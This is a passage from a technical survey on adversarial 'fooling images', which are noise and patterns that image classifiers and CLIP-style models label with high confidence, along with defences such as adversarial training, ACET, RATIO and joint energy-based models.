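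Longer training can blur the template, because later steps depend mostly on the images that are still hard to classify. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Its pattern of positive and negative weights had no obvious connection to either digit, yet shifting every pixel up or down by a quarter of the brightness range according to this pattern raised the error rate to 99%. So even a linear classifier gives a visible template only if its weights look like one.

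In a network with hidden layers, the gradient changes with the image. With one layer of ReLUs, the gradient of a class's logit is the sum of the active units' input weights, each multiplied by that unit's weight to the class, and the set of active units changes as the image changes. A single unit may respond to a stroke or a blob. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters at every position and then discard much of the information about where each filter responded, so scattered strokes can raise a logit about as much as the same strokes joined into a digit.

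An image that looks like static can also get a confident classification, because many tiny changes add up. If an image has n pixel values and the weights have average size m, moving every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by εmn. With ε = 0.1 and m = 0.01, the score rises by 0.8 for a digit image of 784 pixels and by 151 for a colour image of 224 by 224. Larger networks usually have smaller weights than this, but the effect is still strong enough that Goodfellow and colleagues attribute most misleading inputs to it.

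A 2015 blog post, *My artificial neural networks are not human*, describes a pixel search on a small digit network with an accuracy of about 98%. Gradient descent reached between 96% and 99.8% confidence for nine digits, but only the 7 looked plausible, and the search for a 1 never got past 12%. An evolutionary search often exceeded 99.99% with images that were mostly noise. Averaging 1,000 of the noisy images for "2" revealed a faint 2. Each image apparently contained a weak template hidden by noise, which the search did not penalise.

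Nguyen and colleagues used LeNet, a small convolutional network with an error rate of 0.94% on handwritten digits. When they evolved each pixel separately, every run produced images within 50 generations that LeNet labelled as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence. The images looked like static. When they instead evolved small networks that generate patterns, the images contained bars and strokes, and LeNet again labelled them with 99.99% confidence. These images weren't recognisable as digits either, though those labelled 1 tended to have vertical bars and those labelled 2 tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half.

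The results for gradient ascent are similar. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) started from noise and reached 100% confidence on three digit classifiers. One classifier produced an almost legible 3, 4 and 7. Three much deeper networks for CIFAR-10 photographs produced unrecognisable noise, although the "ship" images from two of them had extra blue near the corners.

### Classifiers of photographs

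Nguyen and colleagues suspected that digit classifiers might be easy to fool because their training sets are small, so they repeated the experiment on AlexNet, which was trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Evolving individual pixels was much less successful than it had been with digits. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the classes was only 21.59%, although 45 classes had images with at least 99%. Images evolved with pattern-making networks reached a median confidence of 88.11% in 5,000 generations, about the same as AlexNet's confidence on photographs it labels correctly.

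The patterns often include a feature of the class. The image for "starfish" has orange on blue, the one for "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the one for "remote control" has a grid of buttons. People rarely guess the label but can often see the connection once they know it. The pattern-making networks were capable of producing recognisable pictures. Visitors to a website had used the same kind of network to breed such pictures by choosing the ones they liked, and AlexNet's top label for those pictures often related to the name the visitors gave them. A search for confidence alone did not require a recognisable part to develop into a whole object.

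Many patterns repeat the same element across the picture. When Nguyen and colleagues erased some copies, the classifier's confidence often fell slightly. An image with many pairs of fox ears can therefore get a higher confidence than one with a single pair. Confidence was lowest for dogs and cats, perhaps because ImageNet has so many similar breeds.

Gradient ascent produced another kind of picture, mostly unrecognisable, at 99.99% confidence. A penalty on pixel values made the objects somewhat easier to recognise and lowered the average confidence to 98.6%. With stronger blurring, many classes never reached 99%, but some of the pictures were clearer.

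### Noise without a search

Goodfellow and colleagues showed that some classifiers are confident about noise even without any search. They drew every pixel value from a standard normal distribution and counted an error whenever the classifier gave any class a probability above 0.5. They call inputs like these, which belong to none of the classes, rubbish-class examples. The table includes maxout networks, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only to inputs near learned centres.

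| Classifier | Data | Errors on noise | Average confidence in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxout with softmax | Digits | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout with a separate yes-or-no output per class | Digits | 68% | 87.9% |
| Linear with softmax | Digits | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network | Digits | 0% | n/a |
| Convolutional maxout | CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |

Most of these values lie outside the range from 0 to 1, so the digit inputs are not valid images. They are also about three times as far from a black image as a typical digit. The high confidence is therefore to be expected if these networks become more certain far from their training data, as in the scaling theorem for ReLU networks.

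The digit network labelled 45.3% of the noise images that fooled it as 5 and none as 8. On CIFAR-10, 49.7% were labelled "frog", and five of the ten classes, including "truck" and "airplane", never appeared. An entropy search started from this noise would probably reinforce those labels.

An untargeted search may never end in a particular class, even if a single targeted step from noise would reach it. Goodfellow and colleagues took one gradient step from fresh noise towards a chosen CIFAR-10 class. This succeeded every time for trucks and 24.7% of the time for airplanes, the hardest class, with an average of 75.3% over all ten classes.

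They concluded that evolution was unnecessary, except perhaps on ImageNet, and that the elaborate patterns Nguyen and colleagues found came from the pattern-making networks rather than the classifier. That seems right for the symmetry and repetition, but it doesn't explain why the baseball pattern has red stitching, since those networks could have drawn something else.

### The Inception Score as an entropy test

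The closest published test of the entropy objective with a variety term comes from research on image generators. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016) introduced the Inception Score to rate generated images automatically. It uses Inception, an ImageNet classifier, and its logarithm is the batch objective for certainty and variety, with λ = 1 and the sign reversed:

ln IS = H(p̄) − average of H(p_i),

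where p_i is the prediction for image i and p̄ is the average prediction. With 1,000 classes, the score ranges from 1 to 1,000. It correlated well with people's ratings of generated images, and its inventors intended it to measure "objectness", meaning how clearly an image shows some object.

In *A Note on the Inception Score*, Barratt and Sharma (2018) measured a classifier's average entropy, which converts to 1.37 nats for ImageNet photographs, 3.23 for CIFAR-10 photographs and 4.51 for uniform random pixels (the maximum is 6.91). The classifier was therefore quite uncertain about noise within the valid pixel range, unlike Goodfellow and colleagues' classifier when given unbounded noise.

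To see how high the score could go, Barratt and Sharma started each image from uniform noise and took 100 sign steps of 0.001 to raise the probability of one class, cycling through all 1,000 classes from image to image. No pixel value could change by more than 0.1, and the resulting images still look like noise, but they scored a near-perfect 986.10. Real ImageNet photographs scored about 64 by the usual procedure, which averages over batches of 5,000, and the best generators of the time scored around 10.

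Since H(p̄) can't exceed ln 1,000, a score of 986.10 also means that the average entropy was at most 0.014 nats. By the bound relating entropy to confidence, average confidence was at least 98.6%.

Barratt and Sharma then replaced the starting noise with pictures from a generator trained on CIFAR-10. The resulting images scored about 900 but looked no more natural than the generated pictures. Static and rough photographs can therefore satisfy the same objective almost equally well, and the starting image determines which of them the search produces.

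The experiment shows that unrecognisable images can come within 0.014 nats of the combined objective's minimum, so a low value is no evidence that a batch contains recognisable objects. The correlation with human ratings came from images made by generators, and it can fail when a search optimises the score directly. The experiment doesn't show where descent on the combined objective would lead, because each search targeted one class and the researchers supplied the variety by cycling through the classes.

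### Transfer and retraining

A second network often gives fooling images the same label as the network they were made on, so the images don't depend only on accidents of one network's training. Nguyen and colleagues evolved patterns on one network and classified them with another that had the same design but different random initial weights. The top labels matched for 64.4% of the ImageNet patterns and 46.0% of the digit patterns, compared with about 0.1% and 10% for unrelated labels spread evenly over the classes. Both networks had over 99% confidence in the same label for 6.1% of the ImageNet patterns and 27.3% of the digit patterns.

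Transfer was weaker between different designs. AlexNet gave the same label to 20.7% of the patterns evolved on GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, and GoogLeNet gave the same label to 17.3% of those evolved on AlexNet. Averaging the confidence of three different networks didn't prevent fooling. After 4,000 generations, evolution had found images with an average confidence of at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

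Adding fooling images to the training data, an obvious defence, did not steadily lower the classifier's confidence in new ones. Nguyen and colleagues added 6,000 fooling images to the digit training set as an eleventh class, trained a new network and evolved fresh images against it. They repeated this until they had 15 networks, adding 1,000 images each time. The median confidence of the new fooling images ranged from about 73% to 99.97% across the retrained networks, and was 99.15% for the last.

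On ImageNet, by contrast, training a new network with 9,000 fooling images as a 1,001st class cut the median confidence that evolution could reach from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the new network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from the breeding website into the fooling class. It had apparently learned to detect the style of the pattern-making networks, which is easy to tell apart from photographs. The search also used that style, so the result doesn't show that the network would resist static or images made by gradient ascent.

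### Transformers and image-text models

In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated the evolutionary searches on AlexNet and two later ImageNet classifiers, the convolutional ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They also tried a simpler search, which starts from a black image, changes one randomly chosen colour value at a time and keeps each change only if it raises the target class's probability. The table gives the median confidence over 1,000 classes and the number of images tested per class.

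| Search | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved patterns, 2,000 | 90.8% | 51.6% | 79.5% |
| Evolved patterns, 50,000 | 99.2% | 81.8% | 92.4% |
| Evolved static, 8,000 | 25.9% | 28.7% | 95.1% |
| Evolved static, 50,000 | 99.9% | 79.5% | 99.5% |
| Single-value changes, 50,000 | 96.9% | 98.0% | 99.6% |

With the original settings, the AlexNet results closely match those of Nguyen and colleagues. With longer runs, static on AlexNet rose from 25.9% to 99.9%. The earlier search therefore fell short mostly because it stopped too early, and static that fools ImageNet classifiers is not rare. ViT-B/16 was the easiest to fool with static and single-value changes, even though it is the most recent design of the three. The single-value search produced nearly black images, with 1% to 4% of the values changed.

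Gupta and colleagues also retrained each classifier with 10,000 fooling images as an extra class. On AlexNet, the median for evolved patterns fell from 90.8% to 84.0%, far less than the earlier drop to 11.7%. Nguyen and colleagues had trained a whole new network, while Gupta and colleagues changed only the final layer and left the features below it the same, which probably explains much of the gap. The retrained ResNet-50 resisted static, with a median of 2.6%, but the single-value search still reached 99.7% after 150,000 trials, three times the original number.

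*SPOOK* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026), a later study by largely the same group, extends the single-value search to models without fixed class outputs. It used OpenCLIP, an open version of the image-text model CLIP, and DINOv3, which learns from images alone. The search started from a white image and raised its similarity to a target. The target was a caption such as "a photo of an Irish water spaniel" for OpenCLIP, and the average representation of 50 photographs of a class for DINOv3.

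After 50,000 trials, the intended caption ranked first among 1,000 for 94.1% of the OpenCLIP images, which were white apart from a few coloured dots. The average similarity was 0.331, compared with 0.267 for real photographs of the class. DINOv3 ranked the right class first for 85.8%. Images with the same number of randomly placed dots did no better than chance. Ranking first doesn't imply low entropy, because the lead over the second caption may be tiny, but as in the older work, the images didn't need a recognisable object.

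The search almost always failed when it started from dense noise, although noise is the usual starting point for gradient searches. This may be a limitation of changing one value at a time, since each change has to help on its own against a busy background. Transfer to other models also nearly disappeared. Only 0.6% of the images made for OpenCLIP retrieved the right class on DINOv3, and 1.1% did so on an OpenCLIP model that divides images into larger patches. Mild JPEG compression reduced OpenCLIP's success on a sample of targets from 93.8% to 14.1%.

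### Why the images are unrecognisable

Nguyen and colleagues favour the explanation that classifiers learn only what separates the classes. Training rewards an accurate p(y|x), the probability of a label given an image, but does not require the classifier to learn p(x), the probability of the image itself. If red stitching on white appears only in photographs of baseballs, the classifier can identify them by the stitching alone, so it may label an image a baseball even when the ball is missing. The starfish colours, the repeated buttons and the bars in the digit images fit this explanation. It accounts less well for static, in which people can find no part of the object.

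A model that also learned p(x), the distribution of inputs, might assign a low probability to a fooling image. Goodfellow and colleagues tested one digit model trained to represent the images as well as their labels. Its error rate was 0.88% on ordinary digits and 97.5% on digits whose pixels they had changed by up to 0.25, so this kind of training is not enough to prevent errors on altered digits. But they did not test noise images, and they measured whether the label was right, not whether the model gave the input a low probability.

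A second explanation is that training leaves most of the input space unconstrained. The margins of digit images are an example. In a network that connects every pixel to every unit of the first layer, each update to a weight is proportional to its pixel's value. If the pixel is always blank, the weight keeps its random starting value unless a penalty shrinks it. A search then adjusts the margin according to these random weights. The blogger tentatively suggested that uninformative margins caused the noisy backgrounds. The blogger also tested the network on hand-drawn digits. For a 9 that reached the edges, no output exceeded about 2%. The network classified a large 2 as a 5 with over 99.9% confidence, but it correctly labelled a smaller 2 with a clear border.

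The noise experiments support this explanation more directly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network to make no errors on Gaussian noise, and its accuracy on digits didn't suffer. Training on digits had evidently not determined how the network behaved on noise. Noise altered by one gradient step still fooled it, so the extra training had fixed its behaviour in only a small part of the input space. Elsewhere, a network's behaviour depends on the form of the model, which is why the RBF network made no errors on noise and the linear one made many.

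The images may also contain features that help to predict labels but that people don't notice or use. Transfer is the main evidence, because networks with different random weights are unlikely to respond to the same pattern unless they learned it from the training data. In a related result, Goodfellow and colleagues found that when a deep maxout network and a linear classifier both mislabelled the same altered digit, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time.

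Networks with similar designs and training could share a flaw, so their agreement doesn't prove that a shared feature is useful on real photographs. The nearly blank images made for OpenCLIP hardly transfer to other models, which suggests that they depend on details of OpenCLIP itself. Other optimised images seem similarly fragile. *FoCLIP* (2025) altered images to raise their CLIP similarity to a text. Converting the altered images to greyscale removed 63.2% of their score on average, compared with 8.5% for the originals, so much of the gain must have depended on colour patterns that matter far less in the unaltered images.

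## What the search produces from classifiers trained to resist it

The same search produces different images when a classifier has been trained so that small changes to the input don't change its labels, as expected if ordinary training is what makes the images unrecognisable. On these classifiers, the search often adds visible ears, wheels or antlers, even without an image prior. But the entropy can still fall close to zero before any such feature appears, and how often that happens depends on what else the training penalised.

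### Adversarial training

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over labelled images. Adversarial training replaces each image's loss with the worst loss nearby:

min over the weights of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y) ],

where x is a training image, y is its label, δ is a change to the pixels, ε limits the size of that change, and L is usually the cross-entropy. Madry and colleagues set out this formulation in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Each training step first freezes the weights and takes several gradient steps on the pixels to raise the loss, moving the image back into the ball whenever it leaves. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. Their best digit classifier kept an accuracy of over 89% against the strongest attacks they tried, and their CIFAR-10 classifier kept 46%.

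An example with two measurements per input shows why this training changes the input gradient. Suppose the first measurement averages +1 in class A and −1 in class B, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the two vary independently and follow bell curves, the second separates the classes better, because its averages lie five standard deviations from the midpoint, compared with two for the first. The most accurate linear classifier gives the second measurement about 62 times the weight of the first. A search for class A on this classifier would therefore change almost only the second measurement.

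An attacker who can move the input by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.5 can make this classifier get nearly every input wrong, because a shift of 0.1 is enough to cancel the second measurement. The linear classifier with the fewest errors under attack gives the second measurement only a fifth of the first's weight. It misclassifies about 15% of attacked inputs, and its error rate on unaltered inputs is 2%, compared with almost zero for the original classifier. A search on it mostly changes the first measurement. In a photograph, the first measurement might be the shape of an animal and the second a faint texture that nobody notices.

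The same reasoning applies to an entropy search. The input gradient of H is a weighted sum of the logits' input gradients, ∇z_j, and adversarial training changes those gradients whatever objective the search later uses. The targeted experiments below are therefore good evidence about the kind of feature an entropy search would add, but not about which class it would reach.

### Images from one robust classifier

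In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) generated images using only an adversarially trained ResNet-50. They fitted a multivariate normal distribution to each class's training images, matching the average image and how pairs of pixel values vary together. They then drew a starting image from this distribution and minimised the cross-entropy for that class, keeping the image within a fixed Euclidean distance of the start.

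The appendix of *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* lists the ImageNet search settings as 60 steps of size 1 within a radius of 40. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image, that radius allows each value to change by about 10% of the brightness range. The training radius was 3, which allows about 0.8% per value. The search could therefore move up to 13 times as far from the starting image as the changes used in training, so the training objective alone doesn't explain why the final images look right.

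The images also look right when the search isn't confined to a small ball. In another experiment, Santurkar and colleagues started from photographs, set the radius to 300 and took 500 steps towards a chosen class, and the results still resembled that class. Two ImageNet photographs typically lie about 130 apart, according to the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, so a radius of 300 hardly constrains the image.

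On ImageNet, the generated images had an Inception Score of 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, and 332 for real photographs. (Barratt and Sharma's scores came from different code and aren't comparable.) On CIFAR-10, the robust classifier's images scored 7.5, below BigGAN's 9.2. The ImageNet images did much worse than BigGAN's on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the feature statistics of generated and real images. They scored 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4, and lower is better.

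Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the two measures disagree because their images are essentially adversarial examples. Such images often fool other networks too, so the Inception classifier may assign them to a class confidently even if they don't look realistic. This seems likely because Barratt and Sharma's altered static also got a near-perfect score. The published samples are better evidence than the score because they were drawn at random and show objects of the right class.

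Part of this success comes from the starting images. A start drawn from the distribution for "cliff" already has the typical colours and layout of cliff photographs, and the search then adds features of the same class. An entropy search has no target class, so it has no class distribution to draw from. A researcher could fit one distribution to all the training images, but the starts would carry less information about any single class.

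The type of ball used in training also affects what the search produces. Santurkar and colleagues used Euclidean balls for their main results. When they instead limited the largest change to any single value, a classifier of horses and zebras appeared to associate horses with blue sky, and turning zebras into horses no longer worked properly. The classifier had only two classes to separate, and the background was enough to tell them apart.

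*Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) adds a stronger image prior by using a robust classifier's gradients to steer a diffusion model, so the generator again supplies much of the picture.

### Penalising confidence near noise

Adversarial training concerns the neighbourhoods of real images. It doesn't tell the classifier what to do with static or with photographs of objects outside its list of classes. Hein and colleagues addressed this with adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), which minimises

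average of L(x, y) + λ E[ max over u near Z of max_k ln p_k(u) ].

Z is a noise image, and u can differ from it by up to 0.3 at each pixel. Half the noise images are training images with their pixels shuffled, and half are uniform noise. All are then smoothed. The inner search runs for 40 steps and looks for the u that gives the classifier's highest confidence in any class. Training then lowers that confidence, pushing the prediction towards uniform.

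They also tested the penalty without the inner search, applying it only to the noise images themselves. The table shows average confidence on noise. "After search" means after their 200-step untargeted search around the noise.

| Training data | Ordinary, plain noise | Ordinary, after search | Noise penalty only, after search | ACET, after search | Test error, ordinary and ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
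| Handwritten digits | 0.463 | 1.000 | 0.102 | 0.162 | 0.51%, 0.66% |
| House numbers | 0.720 | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.101 | 3.53%, 3.52% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.825 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 | 8.87%, 8.44% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.614 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.013 | 31.97%, 32.24% |

On plain noise, both penalties lowered confidence to 0.10 with ten classes and 0.01 with a hundred, the values for a uniform prediction. But on datasets other than digits, the simple penalty left confident images nearby, and only ACET removed the ones this search could find. On CIFAR-10, an average confidence of 0.112 implies an average entropy of at least 2.19 nats out of a maximum of 2.30. The loss in accuracy was negligible.

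A failed search doesn't prove that no confident image exists nearby. A failed entropy search would be even weaker evidence, because the gradient of entropy is zero at a uniform prediction, and a classifier trained with ACET makes that prediction on the noise where the search starts.

The improvement carried over to some unrelated photographs but not to others. ACET lowered the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on pictures of house numbers from 0.800 to 0.263, but left it at 0.764 on CIFAR-100 photographs, which look more like the network's training images. When Hein and colleagues scaled up uniform noise, as in their theorem, the ACET networks still reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor needed to reach it rose from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10 and to about 3 × 10^15 for digits, but stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100. After they clipped the scaled images to the valid range, confidence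 still exceeded 95% on half of the images for house numbers and 3.4% of the images for CIFAR-10.

### Combining the two kinds of training

Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, combined ACET with adversarial training and called the result RATIO. Its objective is

E[ max over ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε_i of L(y, z) ] + λ E[ max over ‖z − x′‖ ≤ ε_o of L(uniform, z) ].

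The first part trains the classifier to give the right label everywhere in a ball around each training image x. The second trains it to give equal class probabilities everywhere in a ball around each unrelated image x′. For CIFAR-10, the unrelated images x′ came from a huge collection of small web images instead of noise. The inner radius ε_i was 0.25 or 0.5, and the outer radius ε_o was 1.

The next table gives their CIFAR-10 results. "Separation" is the chance that the classifier assigns higher confidence to a random test photograph than to a random unrelated image, after a search within a radius of 1 has changed the unrelated image to raise its confidence. Guessing would give 50%.

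| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Average confidence on unrelated images | Separation after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 0.0% | 62.0% | 1.6% |
| Adversarial, radius 0.25 | 94.0% | 65.0% | 55.2% | 42.0% |
| Adversarial, radius 0.5 | 90.8% | 70.4% | 55.8% | 57.4% |
| ACET | 94.1% | 52.3% | 39.1% | 81.9% |
| RATIO, radius 0.25 | 93.5% | 70.5% | 33.9% | 84.3% |

Adversarial training alone barely reduced confidence on unrelated images. RATIO reduced it by almost half and resisted attacks as well as the stronger adversarial training did, while losing 2.7 points of accuracy compared with 5.4 for that training. Accuracy fell further on CIFAR-100, from 81.5% to 74.4%. ACET alone was hard to train on these more varied images. With a ResNet-50, the inner search seemed to fail partway through training, so the CIFAR-10 figures for ACET come from a smaller network.

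One of their experiments resembles an untargeted search. They started from unrelated images and raised the probability of whichever class the classifier already ranked first, at radii from 0.5 to 3. Features of that class appeared with ordinary adversarial training, ACET and RATIO. With adversarial training, however, confidence became high before the features were clearly visible, while with RATIO it was usually high only once they had appeared.

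On an adversarially trained classifier, a search set to stop at 99% confidence may return an image with no visible object, because the classifier can reach that confidence well before recognisable features appear. A longer search from the same start would keep following the gradient and add an object.

Resistance to small changes doesn't fully determine how good the images look, either. For house numbers, the adversarially trained network at radius 0.25 and the RATIO network had almost the same accuracy under attack, 63.0% and 64.8%. But Augustin and colleagues found many visual artefacts in the adversarially trained network's images, while the RATIO network produced plausible digits. They judged the images by eye, but included random selections to avoid showing only the best.

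### Reading the logits as a density

Instead of penalising confidence on selected unrelated images, a researcher can train the classifier to measure how plausible every image is. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, pointed out that the logits can define a joint density over images and labels:

p(x, y) = exp(z_y(x)) / Z.

Z is an unknown constant that makes the total equal one. Adding up over the labels gives the density of the image alone,

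p(x) = Σ_k exp(z_k(x)) / Z.

The logarithm of p(x) is the log-sum-exp of the logits minus ln Z, where Z is the normalising constant. The energy of an image is the negative of the log-sum-exp, so plausible images have low energy. Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) cancels Z and gives the ordinary softmax probabilities. A classifier trained this way is called a joint energy-based model, or JEM.

Low entropy doesn't imply high density, because adding a constant to all the logits leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. An image with logits (10, 0, 0) and one with logits (−90, −100, −100) have the same probabilities and an entropy of about 0.001 nats. The formula for p(x) gives the first image e^100 times the density of the second, but minimising entropy doesn't favour either.

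Grathwohl and colleagues found that JEM's density and confidence can rank the same images differently. They compared CIFAR-10 photographs with uniform noise. The photograph had the higher density in essentially every pair, but the higher confidence in only 41% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. A search for high confidence on this network could therefore start, and perhaps finish, at noise to which the same network assigns extremely low density.

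A search can use both quantities by minimising H(x) − λ ln Σ_k exp(z_k(x)). Differentiating gives

−p_j(ln p_j + H + λ)

for logit j. Descent now raises every logit whose class probability exceeds e^(−H−λ), a lower threshold than before. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, entropy alone raises only the first logit, but with λ = 1 all three rise. The search also no longer stalls at a uniform prediction, where each of the n logits has a gradient of −λ/n. On an ordinary classifier, though, the added term may not measure plausibility.

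### Training a JEM and sampling from it

JEM training maximises ln p(y | x) + ln p(x). The first term is the ordinary classification objective. For the second, the code runs Langevin updates on an image to lower its energy, then changes the weights to raise the log-sum-exp for real images and lower it for generated ones. Grathwohl and colleagues note that this resembles adversarial training, since both methods search over inputs and then train the classifier against the results. An entropy search therefore resembles part of a JEM network's training more closely than it resembles anything in an ordinary classifier's training.

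On CIFAR-10, JEM was 92.9% accurate, while the same design with ordinary training reached 95.8%. Most of the gap came from removing batch normalisation, a standard component that rescales activations, since ordinary training without it gave 93.6%.

JEM's samples had an Inception Score of 8.76, close to that of generators of the time, but a worse Fréchet distance, 38.4 against 25.5 for one of those generators. The 8.76 was computed on only the tenth of samples with the highest class probabilities. Without that selection the score was about 7.8, and scoring the selected samples with other code gave only 7.13. *Score-based Conditional Generation with Fewer Labeled Data by Self-calibrating Classifier Guidance* (2023) describes JEM's images as worse than those of the best score-based models, the family that includes diffusion models.

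Confidence and density also ranked different samples highest. Samples with high class probabilities tended to show clearly centred objects. The 100 samples with the highest density were all cars, and within each class the densest samples had white backgrounds.

Maximising density would therefore not give a typical picture. For example, if an image has 784 independent standard normal values, the density is highest when they are all zero, but almost all random draws lie about 28 away from that point. *Classifiers as generators* makes the same point about searches that raise the log-sum-exp. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) explains that in JEMs, the noise in Langevin updates turns descent on the energy into approximate sampling, so the search doesn't simply move towards the highest density.

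The networks regularly diverged during training, and Grathwohl and colleagues had to restart them from saved copies, lower the learning rate or increase the number of Langevin steps from 20 to 40. To save time, the code stored generated images and resumed updating them later. Images with few updates almost always looked like frogs and those with many looked like cars, so a tally of labels from such a network would partly measure how many updates each image had received. *JEM++* (2021) keeps the same objective but changes the training procedure to improve stability, speed and accuracy.

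For each of three CIFAR-10 classifiers, Grathwohl and colleagues also started from noise and changed the image until the classifier gave "car" a probability above 0.9. The ordinary network's images were unstructured noise. The adversarially trained network's images had some structure but were unrealistic, and JEM's showed parts of cars. They concluded that JEM doesn't confidently classify nonsensical images.

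Augustin and colleagues could not confirm this. In their tests, JEM's average confidence on unrelated images was 69.7%, higher than the ordinary network's 62.0%, and its separation after search was only 14.6%. Both findings can be true, because a search towards one class may produce car parts even if the classifier is already highly confident on other images that don't depict anything, including plain noise. An untargeted search is more likely to reach those images, because it can end in any class.

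### A generative model for each digit

Another design learns a separate distribution of images for each class. Schott, Rauber and colleagues built such a classifier for handwritten digits in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018). Its score for a class depends on how well that class's generative model accounts for the input, an approach they call analysis by synthesis.

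Researchers attacked a digit classifier built to resist such changes, using many methods, including one designed to exploit its structure. Most of the altered digits were much closer to the point where a person would hesitate between the old digit and the new one. Standard digit networks, by contrast, change their labels after small alterations that are meaningless to people, and can assign nearly all the probability to one digit when the image is only static.

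A classifier that uses a separate generative model for each class can still be certain about static. If an image has log-likelihoods of −1,000 under one class and −1,010 under another, softmax gives the first a probability of 99.995%, even though the image is extremely unlikely under both models. Adding the same small constant to every likelihood would prevent this, because the constant would outweigh the likelihoods when all of them are tiny, making the prediction uniform. An entropy search could then succeed only with images that are plausible under at least one of the models.

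Grathwohl and colleagues based their search from noise on this work. They observe that defences built on class-wise generative models had not scaled beyond handwritten digits. It is therefore unclear how well the design would work on photographs.

### Do recognisable images imply human-like boundaries?

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* argues that attacks on classifiers trained to resist them produce changes that are meaningful to people. When Madry and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained digit classifier, allowing a large Euclidean distance from the original image, the search changed the same strokes a person would. It removed part of the loop of a 9 to make a 4 or a 7, and the middle left of an 8 to make a 3. The essay also cites work by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo in which changes optimised on robust classifiers altered people's judgements of photographs too, while random changes of the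 same size did not.

In 2018 Schott and colleagues wrote that, even for handwritten digits, every existing neural network could be misled by changes that were small or meaningless to people. The essay acknowledges that some of the altered digits contain stray pixels, and that attacks using second derivatives or no gradients can still succeed. A commenter on the essay suspects that adversarial training mainly makes networks give less weight to certain features, without correcting the underlying problem.

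In some directions near real images, a robust classifier's label often changes because of something people can see, so the case for human-like boundaries is convincing there. That case doesn't extend to the whole decision region, because a gradient that leads to a recognisable dog doesn't show what the other images labelled "dog" look like. The ImageNet classifier that Santurkar and colleagues used to make their pictures was only 45% accurate, so it disagreed with the human labels on more than half of ordinary photographs.

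A robust classifier's confidence can be worse at separating photographs from noise than an ordinary classifier's. Augustin and colleagues tested a publicly available CIFAR-10 network that had been adversarially trained at radius 0.5. It gave a photograph higher confidence than uniform noise in only 46.1% of pairs, compared with 95.0% for their ordinary network. Their own adversarially trained network, which used more varied training images, reached 83.2%, and RATIO reached 99.9%. Researchers who start a search from noise should therefore measure the classifier's confidence on that noise first, because some of the final confidence may have been present before the search.

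## Working out the shape of the decision regions

An endpoint with 99% confidence shows that the classifier's high-confidence region for that label contains at least one image this search can reach. One endpoint isn't enough to determine the region's volume or where its boundary is. The endpoint could be in the middle of a huge region or at the tip of a thin sliver.

A limit on how quickly the logits can change would extend the result a little. If the top logit leads every other logit by at least m, and no lead can shrink by more than L per unit of distance, the label stays the same everywhere within a distance of m/L. For example, a lead of 6.8 gives 99% confidence if the other nine logits are equal, and with L = 20 the distance is 0.34. A change of this length, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, moves each value by about 1.6 of the 256 brightness levels. Learning about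 the region at a larger scale takes many searches.

### Counting dimensions with random cuts

Fort and colleagues confined each search to a random flat slice of image space and measured how many dimensions the slice needed before the search could reach a chosen class. Every image in the slice has the form

x = x0 + θM,

where x0 is a training image of a different class, the rows of M are d random perpendicular directions, and θ is a list of d numbers. Adam adjusts only θ, starting from zero, to raise the probability of the chosen class. With d = 1 the search can only move along a line, while with d equal to the full input dimension D it can reach any image.

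Fort and colleagues repeated this ten times at each of many values of d and fitted a curve to the final probabilities. They define the critical dimension, d*, as the value of d at which the curve reaches 50%. A class with a probability above 50% is certain to be the top label. The effective dimension of the class's region is D − d*.

The subtraction comes from dimension counting. Two random lines in a plane nearly always cross. In three dimensions, two lines nearly always miss, but a line and a plane nearly always meet. In general, random flat sets of dimensions a and b in a D-dimensional space nearly always meet if a + b is at least D. Equivalently, a flat set can be described by c equations, and a search with d adjustable numbers can normally satisfy them all once d reaches c, so d* estimates c.

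Decision regions aren't flat sets, however. A small enough change to any image leaves its class probability above 50%, so the region has all D dimensions in the ordinary sense. The effective dimension instead measures how large the region looks from the starting image. Imagine projecting the region onto a sphere of radius 1 around x0, as stars appear on the night sky. The Gaussian width of the projected set S is

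w = E[ max over u in S of ⟨g, u⟩ ],

where u is measured from the centre of the sphere and g is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. In words, we pick a random direction, find how far the set extends that way, and average over directions. The square of w acts as the dimension. For a flat set of n dimensions passing through x0, w² is about n.

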